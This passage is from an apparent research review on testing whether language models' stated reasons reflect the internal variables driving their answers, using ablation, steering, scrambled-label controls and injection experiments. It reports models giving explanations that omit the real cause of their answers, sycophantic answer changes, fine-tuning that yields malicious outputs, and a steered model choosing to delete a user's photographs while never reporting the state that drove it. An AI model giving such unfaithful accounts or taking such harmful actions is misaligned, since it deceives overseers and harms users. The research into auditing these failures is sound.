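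Results also depend on how the researcher measures the answer. In the four-prompt example, the ablation changes the model's choice on prompt 3, where the probability falls by only 0.10, but not on prompt 1, where it falls by 0.30. Counting flips therefore gives most weight to prompts on which the model was undecided. Probabilities have a different drawback because they change little near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.98 to 0.95 is as large in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as a fall from 0.55 to 0.32. Reporting both the average change in log-odds and how often the choice flips shows when a conclusion depends on the measure.

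An intervention may have no effect because the test is faulty. As a planned positive control, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* steered the model towards a different answer at the point where the model answers. None of the 400 answers changed, although the same method changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere. The paper therefore declared the whole steering test uninterpretable, as it had committed to do beforehand. In the expert study, a suitable positive control is to patch all the activations at a layer from the neutral prompt. If that doesn't change the answer, a null result for one feature at that layer is not evidence that the feature has no effect.

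### Shortlisting by association and confirming by intervention

Association is easier to measure, but intervention is more informative, so the sensible design is to use association to choose candidates and intervention to test them on fresh cases. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did both at OpenAI, though without fresh prompts for the steering. They wanted to know why training GPT-4o to give bad advice in one area made it give malicious answers in others. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training, steered with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious answers.

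Of the ten features, the one with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase in activity, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. A shortlist of the top 100 would have included the strongest feature but only four of the ten. The researchers didn't steer with features ranked below 1,000, so nobody knows how many other important ones rank that low.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a stricter confirmation test, keeping a feature only if steering with it produced malicious answers in the original model and reduced them in the retrained one. They then evaluated the selected features on separate prompts so that chance results on the original prompts couldn't inflate the estimates.

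A study of stated reasons should shortlist features by their association with the answer, Y, even though the study is ultimately about the report, R. A shortlist based on R would tend to leave out features that drive the answer but never affect the report, which are the ones an auditor most needs to find.

Suppose the study starts with 32,000 features and shortlists 100. Cho and colleagues found that their selections became stable at about 4,000 samples, so the association stage uses 4,000 prompts. The confirmation stage uses 500 new prompts and changes each shortlisted feature in three ways: ablation, steering up and steering down. It applies the same changes to 100 randomly chosen features that are not on the shortlist.

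| Step | Calculation | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate all 32,000 features with the answer | 4,000 prompts | 4,000 |
| Record unaltered answers to the new prompts | 500 prompts | 500 |
| Alter the shortlisted features | 100 × 500 × 3 | 150,000 |
| Alter the random features | 100 × 500 × 3 | 150,000 |
| **Total** | | **304,500** |

Altering all 32,000 features in the same way would take 48 million runs. At a tenth of a second per run, the full search would take about 56 days and the two-stage study about eight and a half hours. This difference matters more when each run produces a long answer that another model has to grade. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered it computationally infeasible to try a range of steering strengths on every feature whose activity had shifted.

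In any one test, a candidate with no special effect has about a 1 in 101 chance of showing a larger effect than all 100 random features. The shortlist therefore still needs false discovery control, but across its 100 candidates instead of all 32,000 features.

The shortlist will miss several kinds of feature that drive the answer. A feature with nearly the same strength on every prompt may show no clear correlation, even if the model depends on it. A feature that favours (B) on some prompts and opposes it on others may have a correlation near zero. If a concept is spread across many features, each may correlate too weakly to make the list. Methods that test what each feature adds to the others can also discard a real cause whose effect passes through another feature, as *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) notes.

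Gradients can recover some of these features with little extra compute. One backward pass for each of 500 prompts gives a predicted ablation effect for all 32,000 features, so the researcher could fill half the shortlist from that ranking and half from the correlations. Arad and colleagues offer another filter that takes little compute. It amplifies each feature once on a neutral prompt and measures whether the model becomes more likely to produce the words associated with that feature. Discarding low-scoring features made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark. The filter would take 32,000 runs here, and it could wrongly reject a feature that affects the choice of (B) without promoting any particular word.

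The random features also give an estimate of how much the shortlist missed. If two of the 100 have effects as large as the confirmed candidates, then about 2 per cent of the 31,900 features left off the list, or roughly 640, probably do too. If none does, the 95 per cent upper limit is still about 3 per cent, or 950 features. Testing 1,000 random features and finding none with effects that large would lower the limit to about 95 features, but would add 1.35 million runs.

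## Testing whether the explanation uses the same variable

An intervention that changes the answer supports claim 3, that the internal variable H drives the answer. Tracking also requires claim 4, that changing the same H changes the explanation while the answer stays the same. Eftekharizadeh looked for this kind of dependence in the planted-expert study, but nearly every apparent success failed against a suitable control.

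### The planted expert in full

The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question with and without the expert's sentence, which named a wrong option. The sentence's effect is the difference in how often the model picked that option.

| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's option | Explanations that credit the expert |
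|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

Eftekharizadeh read every match and screened the other explanations for different wordings, so a careless keyword search can't explain the low rates in the last column. However, the explanations stopped after 48 tokens, and longer ones might have credited the expert more often. Qwen3-8B's higher rate is not a sign of better tracking, because it named the expert in 16.7 per cent of cases where it had resisted the advice but only 3.1 per cent of cases where it had followed it.

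To look inside the models, Eftekharizadeh wrote the answer (B) into every conversation and added "Why did you choose (B)? Because". In a paired version, the expert recommended a different wrong option, such as (D), and nothing else changed. This change shifts the probabilities of the explanation's first word. Eftekharizadeh measured the effect of every intervention as a fraction of that shift, so an effect of 1 means the intervention has as large an effect as changing the expert's recommendation.

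If the answer is fixed, the model has to justify a choice it didn't make in cases where it had resisted the expert, so its explanations in those cases aren't reports about a real decision. Dropping those cases would mean selecting cases by their answers, which can create a false link between H and R.

### Three kinds of evidence and a control for each

Researchers usually offer one of three results as evidence that a network uses a variable, but each could also arise in a network that doesn't use it.

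| Evidence | Result that looks like use | Another possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: ablate or patch components one at a time | A few components carry most of the effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any fluent text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
| Transport: copy activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that explains it | The explanation shifts | Any foreign activity would shift it | Activity from a run in which the expert named another option |
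| Recovery: fit a direction that predicts which option the expert named, then edit it | The direction predicts well, and the explanation shifts | The information is present but unused, and any similar edit has some effect | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

In each case, the quantity of interest is the difference between two effects:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched null

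The matched null goes through the same procedure at the same place, but without the identity of the cue.

Attribution failed first, in an earlier test on Qwen3-1.7B with a different cue. The top 24 of 476 components accounted for 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random components did. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42, but on a separate set of questions it was 1.85, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance.

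Transport moved the explanation by nearly the same amount whether the expert in the donor run had named (B) or (D). The shift was 0.194 for (B), about a fifth of the natural shift, and 0.189 for (D). This happened because a misalignment had placed activity from the cue's tokens onto other tokens. Eftekharizadeh corrected the misalignment by using a neutral sentence of equal length. The difference between the two donors was then −0.0017, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

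The size of the patching effect also depended on the neutral sentence. When that sentence instead had the expert recommend an option that didn't exist, patching shifted the explanation about ten times as much, but the shift still didn't depend on which option the donor's expert had named. A researcher who reported only the size of the effect could have wrongly concluded that patching had transferred the cue.

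### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The recovery test is the most targeted of the three. It treats the activation h at the last token before the answer as a sum of a part due to the question, a part β due to the option the expert named, and noise. Subtracting the two versions of the same question removes the question's part, so many such differences together give an estimate of β for each option. The direction for changing (B) to (D) is then:

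v = (β_D − β_B) / |β_D − β_B|

Eftekharizadeh fitted these directions on four fifths of the questions and applied them to the rest. They predicted the differences between runs very well, with an out-of-sample R² of 0.94 or more in every model. The study then edited the activation in two ways:

- **Erase:** remove the part of h along v, giving h − (h·v)v.
- **Replace:** set that part to its value in the run where the expert names (D).

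| Model | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.00% | −0.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.06% | 0.05% |

The effects are percentages of the natural shift, and even the largest, from erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28 per cent. At first, this effect looked specific to that direction. Random directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations had an average effect of −0.07 per cent, so the specificity, which is the difference between the two, was 0.35 per cent. The interval around this difference excluded zero in all three draws of the random directions.

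The scrambled-label control changed the study's conclusion. For each training question, Eftekharizadeh randomly reassigned the option labels, then fitted a direction by the same procedure. Erasing these directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the real direction's effect, with edits of similar size. This failed the rule set in advance, which required the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, with the whole confidence interval below that limit. Using only the random directions as a control would have missed most of this problem.

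The difference from the scrambled directions was still about 0.1 per cent, and it was reliably above zero in two of the three draws, so some of the effect may be specific to (B) against (D). The scrambled directions may also carry more information than intended. Each is a weighted sum of real differences between runs, and about 95 per cent of the variation in those differences reflects which option the expert named. A scrambled direction therefore probably mixes several real contrasts, such as (A) against (C), and erasing it may remove some information about the cue. The control is good evidence that most of the effect isn't specific to (B) against (D), but it may be too strict a test of whether the explanation uses the cue at all.

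### The fourth model's partial pass

Llama-3.2-1B met the rule on one of the two edits. Replacing its direction had an effect of 0.047 per cent, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.075. The scrambled directions reproduced 16 to 23 per cent of this effect, and the random ones at most 4 per cent. Erasing the direction had no clear effect. The result held in all three repetitions, but these redrew only the null directions, so they aren't independent confirmations.

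Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and gives two other possible explanations for it. One is that the edits differed in size. Replacing the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as replacing a scrambled one, and about twelve times as much as replacing a random one. This difference is hard to avoid because the real direction was fitted to detect changes in the cue, so those changes move the activations most along it. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, equally large edits to scrambled directions would reproduce roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the effect, so the result could fall on either side of the limit.

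The other possibility is that the model's explanation depends on whether the expert agrees with the answer, not on which option the expert named. Changing the recommendation from (B) to (D) while the answer stays (B) changes both. Comparing experts who recommend (C) and (D) would keep the disagreement constant, but neither expert could then have caused the answer (B).

### Why failure means "not established"

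These failures don't show that the explanations are independent of the cue. Each edit in the recovery test changed only one direction at one token, and the expert's sentence stayed in the prompt, where the model could read it again. The model may carry the cue's influence in another direction, in a nonlinear form or across several tokens. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, which tends to be early in the network whether or not later computation uses the information there.

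The edits were too weak for the written text to be informative. In one repetition with Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 effects on the text were exactly zero. The model always wrote its most probable next word, so a small change in probabilities usually left the words unchanged. A larger edit did change the text, but Eftekharizadeh didn't increase the strength until an effect appeared, because that would have been searching for a favourable result.

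The study therefore records a failed control as "not established" for the route it tested. An interval can still limit how large a missed effect could be. In the transport result, a cue-specific effect of up to about 2 per cent of the natural shift, in either direction, remains possible. To argue that dependence is absent, a researcher would have to test many more routes and show that the same method detects dependence in a model known to have it.

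A complete test of tracking would also apply the same edit before the model answers. Eftekharizadeh showed that the expert's sentence drives the answer, but chose the direction by how well it encodes the cue. If erasing that direction leaves the answer unchanged, we shouldn't expect the explanation to depend on it.

### Comparing where answers and explanations depend on the network

Patching can also show whether the same parts of a network matter for an answer and its explanation. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, built a score from this comparison. One of their questions asks what kind of parents make the happiest child. They proceed as follows:

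1. Run the original question and record the activations.
2. Replace a few words to favour a different answer, here "parents" with "action", and run it again.
3. In the second run, restore the original activation at one token and layer, and measure how far the probability of the original answer recovers.
4. Repeat this for every token and layer, which gives a map of effects on the answer, M_Y.
5. Make a second map, M_R, for the words of the explanation.

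The score is the cosine similarity of the maps, M_Y·M_R / (|M_Y| |M_R|). It is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern, even if the effects on the explanation are much weaker.

Yeo and colleagues tested six Gemma-2 models on three tasks, with 100 questions per task. Average scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51, and models trained for chat generally scored higher than the corresponding base models. However, the base models' prompts included three worked examples, while the chat models' prompts included none.

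A high score shows that the answer and the explanation depend on similar places in the network, but those places may supply different information to each. Any sensible explanation of the answer may also depend on the same important words in the question. An explanation of the same answer written by another model would provide a matched null for this score. If the first model's map for that text resembles its answer map just as closely, the score is weak evidence that its own explanation draws on the decision.

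The Eftekharizadeh and Yeo studies both examine the explanation's internal computation. Training can also improve explanations when they are judged only by the model's behaviour. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and rewarded two models for mentioning an insertion only when it changed the answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as high as 0.664. This makes the explanations more useful, but a model could improve in this way by learning which kinds of insertion tend to matter, without using the variable that drove the answer.

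### Injecting a state and asking about it

In the expert study, the cause is always visible in the prompt. Natural variation has the same problem, because a state that arises from the prompt always comes with the words that produced it. Injection avoids this by steering the activations while the prompt stays the same. The researcher also decides which cases receive the injection, so differences in topic or difficulty can't explain why reports differ between runs with and without it.

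In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought and asked the models whether they detected one. To make a direction for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracted the average activations for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, reported the injection before using the word, and stayed coherent.

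Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions. Some variants trained to avoid refusals had high false-alarm rates, and no base model detected injections more often than it gave false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found no false alarms across varied prompts, and attributes the ability to detect injections largely to post-training.

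These results are evidence that an internal change can affect a report without passing through the prompt or the model's earlier words. They don't show that the model recognises the change as an injection. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so the model could tell them apart by noticing anything unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even after instructions to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

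Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to explaining an answer. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when Lindsey injected the direction for "bread" into the activations before the reply. The reply was the same in both conditions, so this meets the main requirement of claim 4. The model's report depended on earlier internal activity but was still wrong about the cause, because Lindsey had written the word and the injected state had not produced it.

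### A state that changes choices but not reports

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested a direction that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked what, if anything, had changed. Ferrara takes no position on whether a model feels pain.

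Because the direction changed what the models wrote, a model might infer the state from its own words. Ferrara therefore collected each report twice from the same transcript, once with the direction applied again to the earlier tokens and once without it. Other controls used no direction at all, or random directions that disrupted the output as much as the pain direction did.

In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the smaller models never named pain. In the remaining combination, the model named it in 4 of 120 trials with the direction and in 3 of 120 from the text alone. The 32-billion-parameter model never named it in 2,880 trials.

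The state was still present when the models formed their reports. A probe at that point separated pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 per cent from the text alone. A small set of added weights, trained on 80 tasks, let the models report the state correctly on all 40 held-out tasks. This is a positive control, but it doesn't show that the original models had an unused ability to report the state, since the training may have created a new route from state to words. In a further test on untrained states, the models with the added weights gave the correct label in at most 6 per cent of trials when the wording was the same as in training.

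The direction also changed the models' choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the largest model deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under the sadness direction. In a related task, it named pain in none of the 373 reports that followed a harmful choice. In these tests, H affects the answer, but the report does not reflect it.

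Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara tested different models, much smaller than today's leading ones, and Lindsey's models also missed most injections. Ferrara did find some traces of other states. In 6 of 20 comparisons, models named sadness or fear more often about themselves than about a neutral passage, so a null result for one state shouldn't be extended to all of them.

### When steered wording looks like a report

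Steering a model towards a concept makes it more likely to write related words, whatever the question. Lindsey gives the example of a model asked what it is thinking about while an injection pushes it towards the word "love". It may begin "I am thinking about" out of habit and then write "love", without having recognised its state before writing that word. Asking first whether it notices anything unusual makes this less likely, because the injected word does not answer that question.

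Ferrara steered Llama-3.1-8B with a strong pain direction throughout the question and the reply. The model named pain in 37.8 per cent of its reports about itself and in 38.3 per cent of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. The steering therefore affected the model's writing in general, not only its self-reports. Compared only with an unsteered model, the 37.8 per cent would have looked like successful self-report. The same doubt applies to ratings that change under steering, as in Martorell and Bianchi's study.

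A study of stated reasons can use the specificity formula. The researcher injects the direction for expert advice into prompts that contain no expert, fills in (B) as the model's answer, and asks the model why it chose (B). The researcher also asks the same steered model why another person chose (B). In an invented example, steering raises the share of explanations that credit outside advice from 2 to 22 per cent for the model's own answer, and from 3 to 20 per cent for the other person's. The specificity is (22 − 2) − (20 − 3), or 3 percentage points, whereas the first comparison alone would give 20.

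Access to the text can also produce a convincing result without any steering. In work that Singh and colleagues re-examined, models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels about as well. When Singh and colleagues fitted the probe behind the labels to scrambled data, which removed most of the labels' connection with meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

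One result suggests that a model can learn some things about itself better than another model can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each learned to describe the outcomes of patching experiments, and each predicted the outcomes for its own network better than the other model did after similar training. Comparing models this way is useful for testing any claim of self-knowledge, although predicting patching outcomes is a different task from giving the reason for an answer.

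### A checklist for claims of tracking

| Question about the study | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does changing H change the answer? | H may be present but unused |
| Does changing the same H change the explanation while the answer stays fixed? | The model may have worked out the reason from its answer |
| Is the visible text identical in the runs being compared? | The model may have read the cause in the prompt or in its own words |
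| Does the effect exceed that of a direction fitted to scrambled labels, as well as that of a random direction? | The fitting procedure may produce most of the effect |
| Were the real and null edits about the same size? | The larger edit may explain the difference |
| Does the explanation name the right variable, with few false alarms in unaltered runs? | The model may be noticing that something is unusual, or guessing |
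| Is the effect larger for the model's own answer than for someone else's? | The steering may have changed the wording of everything the model writes |
| Is the effect a meaningful share of what changing the real cause does, and does it reach the written explanation? | The dependence may be too small to matter to a reader |
| Did the researcher fix the site, strength and threshold before seeing the test data? | The result may be the best of many attempts |
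| If the result is negative, did the same method detect a known case? | The test may be too weak to find tracking |

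## Where the comparison with human brain mapping fails

Researchers can analyse a network's activations with the same statistics they use on brain scans, but the results may mean something different. Large brain-behaviour studies describe a population, while a model's stated reason concerns one system. Networks also have no common anatomy. Several explanations can fit the same network equally well, and developers can train a model's stated reasons directly.

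### Between models and within one model

A brain-wide association study explains differences between people, whereas an audit of a model's explanation concerns a process inside that one model. Two measures can be positively related across models but negatively related within each one, or the reverse. Suppose a researcher measures three cases in each of three models, where H is the expert's influence on the answer and R is the weight the explanation gives the expert.

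| Model | (H, R) in the three cases | r within the model | Average H | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 5), (2, 6), (3, 7) | +1 | 2 | 6 |
| Second | (4, 3), (5, 4), (6, 5) | +1 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | (7, 1), (8, 2), (9, 3) | +1 | 8 | 2 |

Within each model, R rises by one point for each one-point rise in H. But the correlation between R and H is −0.71 across all nine cases and −1 across the three models' averages. This reversal could happen if the models that follow experts most come from developers who discourage explanations that mention outside advice.

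A regression can estimate the two relations separately if it includes each model's average, H̄, as well as each case's distance from that average:

R = α + β_within (H − H̄) + β_between H̄

Here β_within is 1 and β_between is −2/3. Only the first describes what happens inside a model.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar made this problem prominent in his field with a 2004 manifesto arguing that psychology lacked "the scientific study of the individual". In *Ergodicity in psychology*, Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) set out his argument that group results apply to each member only if the process is stationary (its statistical properties don't change over time) and homogeneous (those properties are the same for every member). In their example, everyone feels less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious on average. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm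 in psychology*, say that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions.

A network can meet the first condition more easily than a person can. If its weights are fixed and every run starts with a fresh context, one run can't alter the next. The condition can still fail when a developer updates the model or within a long conversation, as the drifting ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study showed. Different models are unlikely to meet the second condition, as the example shows.

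Prompts can differ in the same way. Hamaker and Schuurman describe some children who try harder after feeling more in control of their schoolwork, and others who relax. Raising H might make a model credit the expert more on medical questions and less on legal ones, with an average effect near zero. A psychologist needs many measurements over time to find such a pattern in one person. With a network, the researcher can run a single prompt at several values of H, hold the answer fixed, and plot the effect on the explanation. Reporting the spread of these effects across prompts, as well as their average, would show whether the conclusion applies to most cases.

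Differences between models are still useful evidence. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* argues that researchers can use a formal theory to work out which patterns to expect within and between individuals. In the example, one theory is that reports follow H in every model, but some developers' training discourages mentioning experts. This theory predicts both the +1 and the −0.71, and the researcher could test it by comparing versions of one model with and without that training. Comparing models is also the right design for a buyer who wants to know which one gives more accurate explanations.

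### Matching neurons and features across networks

Unlike brains, networks have no shared anatomy, but a neuron in one network might still have a counterpart somewhere in another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for such counterparts in five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random seeds.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" ran 100 million tokens through sets of five models. For each neuron in one model, it found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. With so many candidates, some correlation is likely by chance, so it subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. It counted a neuron as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5, a threshold it acknowledges is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized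 GPT-2 passed, along with 4.16 per cent of those in the small GPT-2 and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160m.

The universal neurons usually had clear meanings, such as one that was active in medical text. Each network may spread the same information over its neurons differently, so the low percentages don't show that the networks learned different things.

Autoencoder features are less stable in another way, since they can change when a researcher retrains the autoencoder on the same network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group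 recurred in almost none.

A smaller share of features match across seeds in larger dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 91.8 per cent of features matched in an autoencoder with 512 features, compared with 54.5 per cent in one with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found an average match of 93.3 per cent for a dictionary of 15 features.

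| Unit | What the researchers retrained | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in three small language models | The whole network | 1 to 4% |
| 15 autoencoder features | The autoencoder only | 93% |
| 512 autoencoder features | The autoencoder only | 92% |
| 16,384 autoencoder features | The autoencoder only | about 75% |
| 32,768 autoencoder features | The autoencoder only | 55% |

The studies used different models and matching rules, so small differences between the rows mean little. But a search through 32,000 features could easily produce a finding about a feature that the next autoencoder doesn't contain. Researchers can guard against this by training several autoencoders and giving priority to features that recur in nearly all of them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the autoencoders reconstructed the activations mostly from these stable features. Removing the stable features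 affected the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy a similar subspace, or set of directions, from one autoencoder to the next, so they aren't simply noise. A researcher can therefore test the effect of the whole subspace even though the individual features don't recur.

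### A shared atlas of 270 parcels

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the strongest attempt so far to build a common atlas. They took autoencoder features from Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B and measured each feature's activity on sentences from the answers to many benchmark questions. They discarded features that were rarely active or that responded to nearly everything, and grouped the rest by the similarity of their responses. They call the groups parcels, as in brain atlases, although the features in one parcel can come from several layers. Both Gemma models had 270 parcels and Llama had 240.

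A language model then wrote a name, such as "Contradiction Analysis", and a description for each parcel, based on its keywords and the examples that activated it most. To match parcels across models, the researchers used a text-embedding program to find the five descriptions in the other model most similar to each parcel's description. A language model then judged how similar the parcels' functions were.

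Two results support the matches. On held-out sentences, activity in a parcel predicted activity in its match better than activity in a randomly chosen parcel. Three people also reviewed 100 matched pairs from the two Gemma models. By majority vote, they judged 53 pairs identical in function, 24 partly similar and 21 different, with no majority on the other two.

This is good evidence that the models have groups of features (parcels) that respond to similar text, but weaker evidence that those parcels have the same function. Parcels in two networks that both respond to medical text would have similar descriptions and correlated activity, even if the networks used them differently. The human review included no unmatched pairs, so it can't show how often people would call two arbitrary parcels similar. The two models also came from the same family.

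The descriptions predict activity only roughly. When Sun and colleagues used them to predict which parcels would be most active on new examples, the predictions correlated with actual activity at 0.21 in Gemma2-9B-IT and 0.27 in Llama, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the best alternative methods. Changing the clustering settings left most of the grouping intact, but this test used the same autoencoders throughout, so it doesn't show whether retrained autoencoders would produce similar parcels.

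Interventions provide some evidence about what the parcels do. Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to an ability generally, but not always, reduced the probability of correct answers on related tasks more than suppressing unrelated parcels did.

The test most relevant to stated reasons concerned sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user, which resembles following the planted expert. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on parcel activity to distinguish sycophantic responses from independent ones. In Llama, it ranked a random sycophantic response above a random independent one 64 per cent of the time on one dataset and 66 per cent on another, where guessing would give 50. A simpler classifier based on the model's attention to the user's opinion did about as well, at 68 and 66 per cent.

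A researcher who has found a relevant parcel in one model could use the atlas to decide where to look in another, but would still have to repeat the interventions there. Coarser descriptions may transfer better than parcels. Hu and colleagues cite work in which networks carried out a task by much the same steps at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, although the components performing those steps changed.

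### Several explanations can fit one network

Even within a single network, the data may fit more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many unreliable findings share this cause, and gives redundant pathways as an example. Suppose the expert's opinion reaches the answer through pathways P and Q, either of which is enough to make the model choose (B).

| What the researcher does | Model's answer | Prediction if only P matters | Prediction if only Q matters | Prediction if either is enough |
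|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the network alone | (B) | (B) | (B) | (B) |
| Keeps P and removes Q | (B) | (B) | Another option | (B) |
| Keeps Q and removes P | (B) | Another option | (B) | (B) |
| Removes both | Another option | Another option | Another option | Another option |

Researchers often test a proposed circuit (a set of components) by removing everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives. Someone who proposes P would run the second test and find that the model still answers (B). Someone who proposes Q would run the third test and reach the opposite conclusion with equally good evidence.

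The paper describes the general problem with a measure of error. An explanation e predicts the answers to a set of questions about the network, such as what it will answer when only P remains. The error is:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer predicted by e)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Running more prompts estimates L more precisely, but if two explanations have the same true error, even a perfect estimate leaves them tied. In the example, running a million more prompts through the intact network would not separate any of the three explanations, but a single run with P removed would rule out the first.

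New interventions don't always resolve the ambiguity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced each network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of causal alignment with the same network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers can also find a substantially different circuit when they replace the examples of a concept with equivalent ones.

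This redundancy is less of a problem for stated reasons than for detailed circuits, because an explanation mentions the expert, not pathway P or Q. The researcher can define H as the expert's recommendation, whichever pathway carries it, and alter both pathways together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that describing a network more coarsely may handle such redundancy, but adds that current measures of this kind still allow several explanations.

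The reason itself can also be ambiguous. The model may choose (B) because an expert recommends it or simply because an extra sentence mentions it. Both explanations fit every prompt in which the expert recommends (B), so the study also needs prompts in which the expert advises against (B), where the two explanations predict different answers.

The paper also contains a reply to its own argument. It treats explanations as tools for prediction, manipulation and control, and holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. If two explanations answer all the relevant questions equally well, having both is not a problem.

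This is a reasonable standard if the researcher states the purpose in advance. A developer who only wants to predict the intact model's answers can use any of the three explanations in the table, but a developer who wants to stop the model from following experts would waste effort by removing P alone. The tests should therefore include the interventions people intend to make, and the results should list every explanation that still fits. Prediction alone is also too weak a standard for tracking, because another model's explanations can predict an answer nearly as well as the model's own.

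### When developers train the reports

Developers can train a model to give answers that better match its internal workings, whereas brain researchers can't adjust thousands of people's answers to match their scans. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports that models often can't explain their internal processes until they are fine-tuned to do so, and training also made models' stated weights more accurate in Plunkett and colleagues' study. The match between a model's stated reasons and its internal workings may then hold only for the kinds of case that the training covered. In Ferrara's study, models trained to report some states correctly almost never named states they hadn't been trained to report.

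Including a control model that receives ordinary training on the same task helps show whether practice alone makes explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on explanations built to be faithful with models trained only on correct answers. Training on the explanations raised the faithfulness scores of the largest models, which had 13 billion parameters, by 0.09 to 0.29. Training on answers alone often changed the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them, so practice at the task can't explain the gains.

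A model's reports about itself can become more accurate, even on new examples, without drawing on its internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt changed. Both improved on new claims, including claims based on prompts from a different source. The researchers also trained each model on the data about the other. Each then predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

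The study therefore found no evidence of privileged access, which Barez and colleagues define as a model's ability to use internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. Other evidence is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage for all three kinds of internal explanation it tested. But Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) than at predicting other models'.

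To find out how far trained reports can be trusted, the researcher needs cases that the developer left out of the training. Suppose the developer trains a model to report the influence of ten kinds of cue, including expert opinions. The researcher measures the correlation between H and R for those ten and for five others, such as a popular vote or the order of the options. A second model receives the same training examples about the first and makes the same reports. These are some possible results, with invented correlations:

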